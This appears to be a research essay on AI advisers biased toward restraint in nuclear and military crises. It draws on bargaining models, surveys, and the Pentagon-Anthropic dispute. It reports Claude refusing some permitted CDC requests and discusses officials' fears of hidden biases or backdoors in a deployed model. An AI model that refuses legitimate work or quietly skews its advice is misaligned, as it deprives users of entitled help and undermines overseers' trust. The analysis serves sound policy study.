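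Automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the members of parliament, who nonetheless became more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when the decision belonged to an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the politicians may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat gave them a better excuse to retreat. The groups are also not perfectly comparable, because each politician saw both versions and each member of the public saw only one.

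A state that insists on human control probably does give up some bargaining power, though the amount seems small. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a summary for a policy audience, calls the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". The experiment may also overstate what automation would achieve, because participants had no reason to doubt that the system existed. A real government would be reluctant to prove that its system existed by sharing the source code, in case an enemy found a weakness. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim to have automated would, if believed, bring the same benefit without the danger of automating.

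The politicians' figure of 39 per cent is perhaps the most useful for the proposal. They thought there was a substantial chance that a human leader would start a nuclear war over Estonia, and their estimate was no higher when the decision was handed to a machine.

The result is also hard to apply to a conflict-averse AI. Automation makes a threat more credible because a computer has no concern for the consequences of a launch, unless, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, its programmers build that concern in. A conflict-averse AI has that concern built in, so letting it decide would give up human control without making the state's threats more frightening. Human final say weakens those threats only in comparison with a machine programmed to strike, which most of the large nuclear powers have already rejected. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep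 humans in control of nuclear weapons, though Russia has not.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closer than that to an automated threat. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the newspaper article that revealed the system, describes how it worked, based on interviews with people who had designed and run it.

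In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. After that, the station could act without further orders. If its equipment detected both nuclear explosions nearby and a loss of contact with the general staff, it would send a launch order to communications rockets hidden up to 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting signals that fired the missiles below. In a November 1984 test, one of these rockets triggered the launch of a missile in Kazakhstan.

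Accounts differ on how much Perimeter depended on people. Blair writes that a small team had only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in a bunker who would launch the command rockets. In West Hawaii Today (2012), David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, describes duty officers who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, knew Hoffman and had given Blair key details, so the two men's accounts may differ mainly in emphasis. In any case, humans had to activate the system, and they probably also had a part in the launch.

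Perimeter is weak evidence that automation helps a state bargain, because the Soviet government kept it secret. Yarynich thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity", since the system could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Keeping it secret makes more sense if the government wanted to protect its ability to retaliate and had little interest in making new threats.

### Accidents, and threats that humans can make

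Automation also increases the risk of a war that nobody chose. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not pass it to his superiors. In the automated version of the Estonian scenario, the same kind of false alarm could launch a nuclear weapon. Hackers might also cause a launch or prevent one. An opponent who fears an accident has another reason to back down, but the accident would also harm the state making the threat.

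Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers to take such risks mainly when they doubt they could retaliate after an enemy's first strike. Perimeter fits this expectation, which implies that the credibility lost through human control will matter most to governments with vulnerable arsenals.

Human leaders have other ways to make threats credible. Fearon argued that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands by making it impossible or very damaging to back down. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to *Untied Hands*, disputes that states behave this way. Reiter finds that alliance treaties since 1945 have all left their members room to stay out of a war, and that states have not tried to gain credibility by giving computers the ability to start one. To show resolve, states more often make some sacrifice in advance, which shows that they care about the issue but leaves them free to retreat.

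Reiter accepts that tying hands could often work, but argues that governments avoid it because they fear being unable to stay out of the wrong war. If Reiter is right, governments that leave the final say to humans give up very little that they would have used.

Human leaders can also be frightening because they are unpredictable. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if a single nuclear missile from Cuba struck any country in the western hemisphere. Schelling thought this probably contradicted Kennedy's policy of matching the response to the provocation, but he did not find it entirely incredible, because even a responsible government cannot guarantee its own moderation. Clifton's suggestion that human stubbornness might survive in AI-assisted bargaining relies on a similar idea. Even if an AI adviser recommends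 calm, the opponent still has to consider what an angry president might do.

The first doubt therefore seems manageable, but the second is more serious because an adviser can weaken a threat even if the leader keeps full formal authority to carry it out.

### How often a leader can safely follow the adviser

Extending the earlier bargaining example shows how. A and B still dispute a prize worth 100, A's leader would rather fight than accept less than 45, and war is worth 30 to B. B makes one final offer. A's adviser treats war as costing A 35 instead of 15, so it values fighting at 60 − 35 = 25 and recommends accepting any offer of at least 25. Let d be the leader's deference rate, treated as a probability.

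B has two offers to consider. If it offers 45, the leader and the adviser both favour accepting, and B keeps 55. If it offers 25, only the adviser favours accepting. With probability d the leader gives way and B keeps 75, and otherwise there is a war worth 30 to B. On average, this gamble gives B

75d + 30(1 − d) = 30 + 45d.

An offer between 25 and 45 is no more likely to succeed than 25 and leaves B with less, while an offer below 25 makes war certain. B therefore gambles on 25 when 30 + 45d is more than 55, which happens when d is above 5/9, or about 0.56. War then follows with probability 1 − d.

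| Deference rate (d) | B's average result from offering 25 | What B offers | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43.5 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 57 | 25 | 40 per cent | 33 |
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

At a deference rate of 0.3, human final say protects A completely. B knows the adviser would accept 25, but the leader overrules it too often for the gamble to be worthwhile. At a rate of 1, there is also no war, but A gets 20 less than its leader could have had.

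The danger of war lies in between. As d passes 5/9, the chance of war jumps from zero to 44 per cent, then falls as the leader becomes more obedient. At 0.6, B accepts a 40 per cent chance of war for an average gain of just 2. War becomes possible because B is confident enough in the adviser's influence to make an offer that A's leader will sometimes refuse, not because the leader has become more aggressive.

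Without the adviser, B would have offered 45 and there would have been no war, so in this example the adviser can only do harm. But it could prevent a war if B misjudged what A would accept. Suppose B doesn't know about the adviser, wrongly believes that A would settle for 40, and offers that. A's leader alone would fight. A leader with a deference rate of 0.5 would accept half the time, and each acceptance would leave A 5 worse off than fighting. Since 0.5 is below the threshold, B would have no reason to risk offering 25 even if it later learned everything about the adviser. A moderate deference rate could therefore prevent some wars without inviting exploitation.

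The safe rate of deference depends on how far the adviser leans. The threshold of 25/45 is the two sides' real combined costs of war (15 + 10) divided by the combined costs as the adviser counts them (35 + 10). An adviser that puts A's costs at 20 is safe up to a deference rate of 25/30, or 0.83. One that puts them at 60 would accept a settlement that left A with nothing, and B would gamble at any rate above 25/70, or 0.36. A government that wants to defer to its adviser often should therefore choose one with only a slight lean. The threshold also rises with B's own costs of war. If these are 30 instead of 10, the threshold for the original adviser is 45/65, or 0.69.

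### When the assumptions change

The example treats d as the same for every offer, but a leader may follow the adviser more readily when little is at stake between the two. Suppose the leader would accept 25 only half the time but would accept 40 95 per cent of the time. Offering 25 gives B an average of 52.5, which is worse than the safe 55. Offering 40 gives B 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 30 = 58.5, so B offers 40. A loses a little and runs a 5 per cent risk of war. Even a leader who would never accept a humiliating deal on the adviser's recommendation could therefore lose ground through a series of small concessions.

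The assumption of a single offer matters even more. If B can offer 45 after a refusal, it risks almost nothing by trying 25 first, so it will do so even when d is low. At a deference rate of 0.3, B would average 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 55 = 61. There would be no war, but A's average would fall to 39. A competent adviser, even a conflict-averse one, should anticipate the second offer and tell the leader to refuse 25, because 45 is better for A and just as peaceful.

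The gamble therefore ends in war only if B's offer is truly final. But B would also rather concede 45 than fight, so its refusal to improve the offer is a threat it would not want to carry out. B has to commit itself, for instance with a public ultimatum, and A's leader might do the same by promising never to accept less than 45. That promise would reduce d to zero if B heard it in time. If both sides commit themselves before hearing from each other, they reach the stalemate that Schelling warned about. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes the same outcome for AI systems, where one commits to demanding half of a resource and the other to demanding 70 per cent.

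The adviser in the example also has no skill at finding deals. Suppose it could find a trade, such as letting B keep a ridge B wants for its defences, that adds 20 to B's result from any settlement without making A worse off. B would then get 75 from the safe deal and 30 + 65d from the gamble, and the threshold would rise from 0.56 to 0.69. A leader with a deference rate of 0.6 would no longer face a risk of war, but one who nearly always follows the adviser would still be open to exploitation.

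### Whether an opponent could predict the adviser

All of this requires B to know something about A's adviser and how often A's leader follows its advice. If A uses a commercial model, or one whose weights anyone can download, B may be able to learn how it advises by giving the same model crises to judge. Researchers have already published hundreds of thousands of such judgments by models. Payne's simulations also suggest how an opponent might use this knowledge, because models that came to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 put more pressure on it.

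B's copy of the adviser would differ somewhat from A's, which would have its own instructions, secret intelligence and perhaps extra training. Elbaum and Panter changed a model's behaviour greatly with fewer than 50 words. In the nuclear benchmark, answers varied with the state that the model was advising and often from one run to the next. B could overcome the random variation by asking the same question a thousand times and counting how often the model recommends restraint, but it would probably need spies to obtain A's instructions and intelligence.

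B may still need only a rough estimate of the cost A's adviser assigns to war. If that cost is 30, B should gamble when d is above 0.63, and if it is 40, B should gamble when d is above 0.50. Mistaking one for the other changes B's decision only when d is between 0.50 and 0.63. Testing the model in the wrong kind of crisis would be a more dangerous error. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and much less so in games with one. An opponent who had studied only games without a deadline could make a low offer in a crisis that had one, expect the adviser to recommend accepting it, and end up at war.

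The deference rate is harder to learn because it depends on people. Later experiments on automation bias give some idea of how often humans follow machines, but B cannot question a copy of A's leader and would have to rely on past crises, leaks and guesswork.

Keeping the adviser's leaning secret can therefore protect A. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that the adviser would accept 25, and assumes a deference rate of 0.8. The chance that A accepts 25 is then 0.4, so B makes the safe offer of 45. If B knew that the adviser would accept 25, that chance would be 0.8, and B would gamble on the lower offer.

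Secrecy about the deference rate can make war much more likely. Suppose A's leader follows the adviser only 10 per cent of the time, but B believes the figure is 70 per cent. B expects an average of 61.5 from offering 25, makes the offer, and gets a war nine times out of ten. That risk is much higher than in any row of the table, even though A's leader rarely follows the adviser. This is an example of Fearon's problem of private information. A would like to tell B the true rate, but B can't rely on the announcement because a leader who always obeyed the adviser would make the same one.

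There is little direct evidence on how real officials would react to such uncertainty. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes crisis games from early 2023 in which 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience faced a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and the other did not. The two groups' choices in the opening round did not differ significantly, although the players without the estimate wanted more diplomacy to learn about the rival. With so few players, the games could have missed a small or moderate effect. The estimate also covered only the capabilities of the rival's AI, not whether it leaned towards peace.

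Some of the methods that DiGiovanni suggests for AI systems, such as publishing a specification that outsiders can audit, would not help A prove that its leader is independent, and they would reveal how the model behaves, which A would prefer to hide. DiGiovanni also discusses closing the channels through which one side learns of the other's commitments, to show that pressure will not work, but this is risky if both sides do it. A public record of the leader overruling the adviser would be better evidence of independence, since an obedient leader would not have one. However, leaders might start to reject good advice in minor disputes to look tough in the next serious one.

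## What governments have demanded of military AI and what they have accepted

These calculations matter only if the third premise is true, which is that governments would accept a conflict-averse AI as an adviser, even if they would refuse the same AI as a negotiator. No government seems to have faced that choice in public, so the evidence has to come from how governments have treated other military uses of AI. Most of the large nuclear powers have readily promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. The United States, at least, has been much less willing to let a supplier limit how it uses AI.

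### Promises about nuclear launch

| State | Source and date | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Policy, which a later administration can replace |
| Britain | Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Policy |
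| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
| China | Joint position with the United States after Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima, 16 November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, with no means of verification |
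| Russia | Nuclear doctrine, November 2024 | The president decides on nuclear use; no promise about AI | Presidential decree |

The American and French promises cover slightly more than the launch itself. They include actions critical to "informing" a decision, so a human has to be involved somewhere in preparing what the president hears. An AI could still draft the advice, and the draft could be biased for or against using nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

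Congress has put a similar principle into law, but only as a statement of policy. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. None of the other four governments appears to have turned its position on AI into binding law.

Governments have also been wary of letting others write their commitments on human control. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 100 states in favour and the United States and Russia among those against. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the American government already had a policy of human control, so it may have been objecting more to others setting the rules than to keeping humans in control of missile launches.

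The main development of 2026 was an attempt in Congress to make the American promise stricter. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Her bill would also require senior defence officials to approve what Responsible Statecraft describes as "high-consequence" uses of AI and to notify Congress of them. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text faced an uncertain path through Congress.

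Even strong promises about launch do not cover most decisions in a crisis. An AI handling A's side of the border dispute could send B an ultimatum, move two divisions to the frontier and then settle for a share worth 31 without breaking any promise in the table.

The Senate draft is broader than the promises. It would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and military AI so that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", including conventional force. Its practical requirements include ways for an operator to intervene or shut a system down. However, an ultimatum or an offer of terms is not a use of force, and the rules on software that only advises are even more limited.

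This is encouraging but limited evidence for the third premise. Governments that have promised to keep humans in charge should have no objection to the part of the proposal that gives humans the final say. They seem to have given up little bargaining power by making that promise. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human launch authority as a broad political principle that still needs operational safeguards. Accepting an adviser that favours restraint would be a bigger commitment for a government, and no promise in the table includes it.

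### What American practitioners would rule out

Officials might be willing to go further than their governments' formal promises. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this, from a survey of 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. About 87 per cent of them had worked or still worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of that group, nearly half had served in the defence department and about a third in the State Department.

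The survey, which ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, asked respondents which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. Of the respondents, 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent wanted to stop AI from autonomously controlling nuclear command systems. Red lines that were not specific to nuclear weapons had less support. About 70 per cent would bar AI from starting military actions that could lead to escalation between states, 65 per cent would ban autonomous operational escalation, and 56 per cent would ban lethal autonomous systems that act without human authorisation.

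The 31-point gap between nuclear use and operational escalation matches the gap in the official promises. Respondents were choosing red lines to propose, and some might have left one out because it seemed too vague or impossible to enforce, so the gap does not mean that a third of them want machines to escalate conflicts.

The sample is also probably biased. The think tank invited 350 people through its professional networks and their suggestions, and paid $150 to those who finished. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already worry about AI may be overrepresented. This probably matters less for the 96 per cent result, which is in line with existing American policy, than for the 65 per cent result, where a different sample might not have produced such a clear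 majority.

Respondents were more positive about advice than about autonomous action. They named cyber defence as the biggest military opportunity for AI, followed by intelligence analysis and decision support. Many insisted that AI should add to human judgment without replacing it, which is close to the arrangement the proposal requires. At least one, however, thought governments should not use AI for national security decisions at all.

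They were less enthusiastic about advice on nuclear weapons. Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, half thought the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits, and only 21 per cent were positive. Their most common fears were mistaken or ambiguous recommendations and automation bias under time pressure, and 62 per cent put each of these in their top three. These people might accept an AI adviser in a trade dispute or a conventional border crisis and still want to exclude it from a president's discussions of nuclear use.

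In a foreword to the survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive, write that American policy keeps nuclear launch decisions "walled off from AI". But they add that AI is spreading through the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of nuclear command.

The published results do not cover whether officials would accept an adviser they knew to favour restraint, which is the central question of the third premise. Someone who wants a human to make every nuclear decision could welcome such an adviser as a check on a reckless leader, or reject it as a machine that would weaken the leader's resolve.

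### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how one government reacted when a supplier insisted on limits. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these restrictions were in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200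 million.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's current title for the secretary of defence), ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. One heading in the strategy reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In another passage, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, he concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend.

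The strategy also told the department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and to make objectivity a main criterion for buying them. This could be a bigger obstacle to a conflict-averse adviser than the contract language. A supplier could sell such an adviser for any lawful use, because the adviser would help with every task and only lean towards restraint in its recommendations, but an official who noticed the leaning might well call it ideological tuning.

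On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

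Anthropic's main argument was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei also told the Pentagon that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in domestic surveillance. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the new terms.

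The Pentagon's case was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memorandum on 2 March that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander has good reason to object to phoning a supplier during an operation. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in wartime, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

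The government acted before that memorandum existed. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

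Officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as a hostile party, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency was already deploying it, according to news reports.

### Two courts and two laws

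Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered an older procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. Anthropic provided evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge thought this did not justify such sweeping penalties,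 although she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the same two judges had suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were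 enough to justify the Pentagon acting.

The ruling conflicts less with the California one than it first appears to. Even if a developer cannot alter a model after delivery, it trained that model and will train its replacement, so a buyer may have reason to care whether it can trust the developer. The two courts also applied different laws, and the appeals judges gave great weight to the government's judgment. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they contrasted financial harm to one company with judicial interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict".

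On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 act remains in force for now.

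### What the dispute shows about advice

The restrictions in dispute concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance, not advice about whether to threaten or fight, so the dispute does not prove that a military will reject any AI that favours restraint. The restrictions were also only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. An officer could have asked Claude Gov whether to accept B's offer of 40, and nothing in the dispute suggests that its answer would have been unusually peaceful. Apart from the argument over terms, Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance.

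The closest example of a problem with the model's own behaviour came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other partners to fix this, and the judge found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. The government still brought up the episode repeatedly in court. But an adviser that refuses requests is easier to notice than one that completes every task while giving extra weight to the harms of war.

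The officials' arguments give reasons both for and against accepting a restrained adviser. Hegseth objected mainly to a supplier having a veto. An adviser has no veto if humans keep the final say, and a leader can reject its recommendation without the supplier's permission. By that reasoning, a government could consistently refuse a restrained negotiator but accept a restrained adviser, as the third premise requires.

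Michael's fear of "hidden biases" supports the opposite conclusion, because human final say gives no protection against a leaning that the human does not know about. A leader might accept an offer of 25 because the adviser's biased estimate of A's losses looked like an ordinary forecast. A government that reacted so strongly to two restrictions it could read in a contract would probably react at least as strongly to discovering an undisclosed leaning.

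The dispute also involved only one administration and one company, and it had become personal and political by the end. It is good evidence that a government may give up a capable model to avoid a supplier's limits, but weaker evidence of how that government would treat a leaning it had asked for.

### Who chooses the leaning

Governments may care less about whether an AI is restrained than about who made it restrained. A state could choose to give its AI adviser a bias toward restraint, for example because its leaders tend to overrate their chances in war. It would decide how strong the bias should be, test the result and adjust it as circumstances changed. A supplier could also train such a bias into its AI for its own reasons and deliver the same one to every customer.

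American politics in 2026 offers some support for this distinction. Soon after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its restrictions, a Republican-led Senate committee approved similar ones. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's draft would ban using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor or profile people in the United States. Officials had called such limits a private veto, but they were handled as ordinary legislation when elected politicians proposed them. The comparison is imperfect, since Congress is not the Pentagon, the draft was not yet law, and human judgment can mean less than Anthropic wanted.

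The bargaining example shows why the difference matters to a state's interests as well as its pride. War would actually cost A 15. Suppose A's ministry chooses an adviser that counts the cost as 20, and A's leader follows it 70 per cent of the time. B would gamble on a low offer only if the leader followed the adviser at least 83 per cent of the time, so it offers 45. The supplier then replaces the model with one that counts the cost as 35, which lowers that threshold to 56 per cent. If B learns of the change, it will offer 25, and A will face a 30 per cent chance of war. A's average result will fall from 45 to 31 (0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 45), even though its leader follows the adviser as often as before. The ministry may not know that the adviser has changed.

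If the adviser is a commercial model, B might even find out before A does.

The facts in the California case suggest that a state could guard against an AI adviser that is too averse to conflict. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, so a new leaning can come only from a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for use. A ministry could add crisis scenarios to similar tests, compare the model's recommendations with the ones its own leaders would want, and reject a model that leaned too far toward avoiding conflict.

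Many practitioners doubt that the government has the skills to do this. Respondents to the think tank's survey complained that the government had no independent capacity to evaluate AI and relied on what companies told it. Checking a model for a leaning is also harder than checking that it works, because the ministry first has to say how much risk of war it would accept for a given stake, which few governments would want to put in writing.

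A ministry could instead start with an accurate adviser and add the restraint through its own instructions. Elbaum and Panter's wargame showed that a few dozen words of instructions can greatly reduce escalation. The ministry would then know where the restraint came from and could remove it in minutes.

That would make the adviser much easier for a government to accept, but less useful for preventing war. A leader set on fighting could delete the instruction and have an adviser that agrees. A government could make this harder by requiring a second official to approve any change, or by forbidding changes during a crisis. Either rule would bring back some of the outside constraint that Hegseth objected to, though the state would now be imposing it on itself.

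### Governments outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence is American. Every respondent to the practitioner survey was based in the United States, and there is no comparable public record of a Chinese or Russian defence ministry arguing with a supplier about what its AI will do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. The review is some evidence of what China's armed forces want to buy, but not of whether they would tolerate an AI adviser that recommended restraint.

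A government that closely controls its AI companies might worry less about a supplier's private agenda, because it could order the supplier to change the model. It might also be less willing to let an official, let alone an AI adviser, contradict its leader. Little evidence supports either guess.

The choice could be hardest for states that buy their AI from abroad. One survey respondent thought the decisive competition might be over which models other countries' governments and militaries adopt as standard. These buyers would be getting the model's leaning against conflict from a foreign company that answers to a foreign government. They would also have to ask whether the model is equally restrained when it advises their rivals. A small defence ministry may have neither the staff to find out nor the leverage to make the supplier change the model.

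## How far a known advocate of restraint can change a leader's decision

The fourth premise is that a conflict-averse adviser would still change a leader's decisions if the government had tested it and knew how strongly it favored restraint before installing it. An obvious reason to doubt this is that the leader could roughly predict each recommendation and so would learn little from reading it.

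### Why a known leaning costs an adviser influence

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker, wants a somewhat different decision and can misreport the facts without penalty. They showed that such an adviser can only indicate which of several broad ranges the truth falls in, and can convey more when the two want similar decisions.

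In the border crisis, suppose B's threat could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and A's leader wants a response of the same strength. The adviser knows the level but wants a response 10 points weaker. If the leader believed exact reports, the adviser would report 40 when the threat was 50. The leader would expect this and add 10 back, so the adviser would go lower still, until the leader could learn nothing from its figures. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the threat is below or above 70. The leader responds with 35 if told it is below and 85 if told it is above. When the threat is exactly 70, the adviser wants a response of 60, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to lie. An adviser that wanted a response only 5 points weaker could credibly distinguish three ranges of threat, while one that wanted it 25 or more points weaker could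 credibly convey nothing about the threat.

A language model may not misreport strategically in this way. If it rates every threat 10 points too low, a leader who has tested it can add the 10 points back and lose no information, but the model's bias toward restraint then no longer affects the decision.

### An example with three advisers

Suppose A's leader must make a yes-or-no decision about using force against B. Force is needed if B intends to advance further and only an attack would stop it. The leader thinks there is a 0.30 chance that force is needed and will use it whenever that chance is above 0.15, so without advice the leader will fight. A threshold of 0.15 makes sense for someone who thinks that failing to fight when force is needed is almost six times as bad as fighting when it isn't.

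A neutral adviser recommends force in 80 per cent of the crises that need it and 20 per cent of those that don't. A conflict-averse adviser does so in 40 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. It requires stronger evidence before recommending force, but it isn't necessarily worse at reading intelligence.

Of 1,000 such crises, 300 would need force and 700 would not. The neutral adviser recommends restraint in 60 of the crises that need force and 560 of those that do not. After that advice, the leader should put the chance that force is needed at 60/620, or about 0.10, and hold back. The conflict-averse adviser recommends restraint in 180 of the crises that need force and 686 of those that do not. Its advice lowers the chance only to 180/866, or about 0.21, so the leader still fights.

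The table also includes a hawkish adviser, which leans towards force (a dovish one leans towards restraint). The hawkish adviser recommends force in 98 per cent of the crises that need it and 60 per cent of those that don't.

| Adviser | Chance that force is needed, after advice of restraint | Chance that force is needed, after advice to use force | Necessary uses of force (out of 300) | Unnecessary uses of force (out of 700) |
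|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 300 | 700 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.63 | 240 | 140 |
| Conflict-averse | 0.21 | 0.90 | 300 | 700 |
| Hawkish | 0.02 | 0.41 | 294 | 420 |

The conflict-averse adviser recommends restraint more often than the other two but prevents nothing. It would change the mind of a leader whose bar was between 0.21 and 0.30, who was already close to holding back. The neutral adviser can persuade leaders with a bar as low as 0.10.

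The conflict-averse adviser is most persuasive when it recommends force, even though a government might have installed it to prevent wars. A recommendation to fight raises the chance to 0.63 if it comes from the neutral adviser and to 0.90 if it comes from the conflict-averse one. A reluctant leader who would fight only above 0.75 would therefore ignore the neutral adviser but act on the conflict-averse adviser's recommendation.

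### Why restraint counts for more from a hawk

The hawkish adviser prevents 280 unnecessary uses of force, although it recommends force in 714 of 1,000 crises. It recommends restraint only when the evidence for it is strong, so the leader can safely follow that advice. Calvert developed this reasoning in 1985 in a model of how rational decision-makers use imperfect advice. The model implies that decision-makers should sometimes choose sources that share their leaning, a habit people usually attribute to a closed mind.

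The leader in the example has good reason to choose the hawkish adviser. Suppose an unnecessary use of force causes a loss of 15 and failing to use force when it is needed causes a loss of 85. The leader should then use force when the probability that it is needed exceeds the bar of 0.15. The average loss per crisis is 10.5 without advice, 7.2 with the neutral adviser and 6.8 with the hawkish one. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because a leader inclined to fight could rationally choose a hawkish AI over both a neutral one and a conflict-averse one.

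*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied Calvert's model to three historical foreign policy decisions. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a policy's dangers in a way a neutral adviser cannot. Such warnings are particularly useful to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

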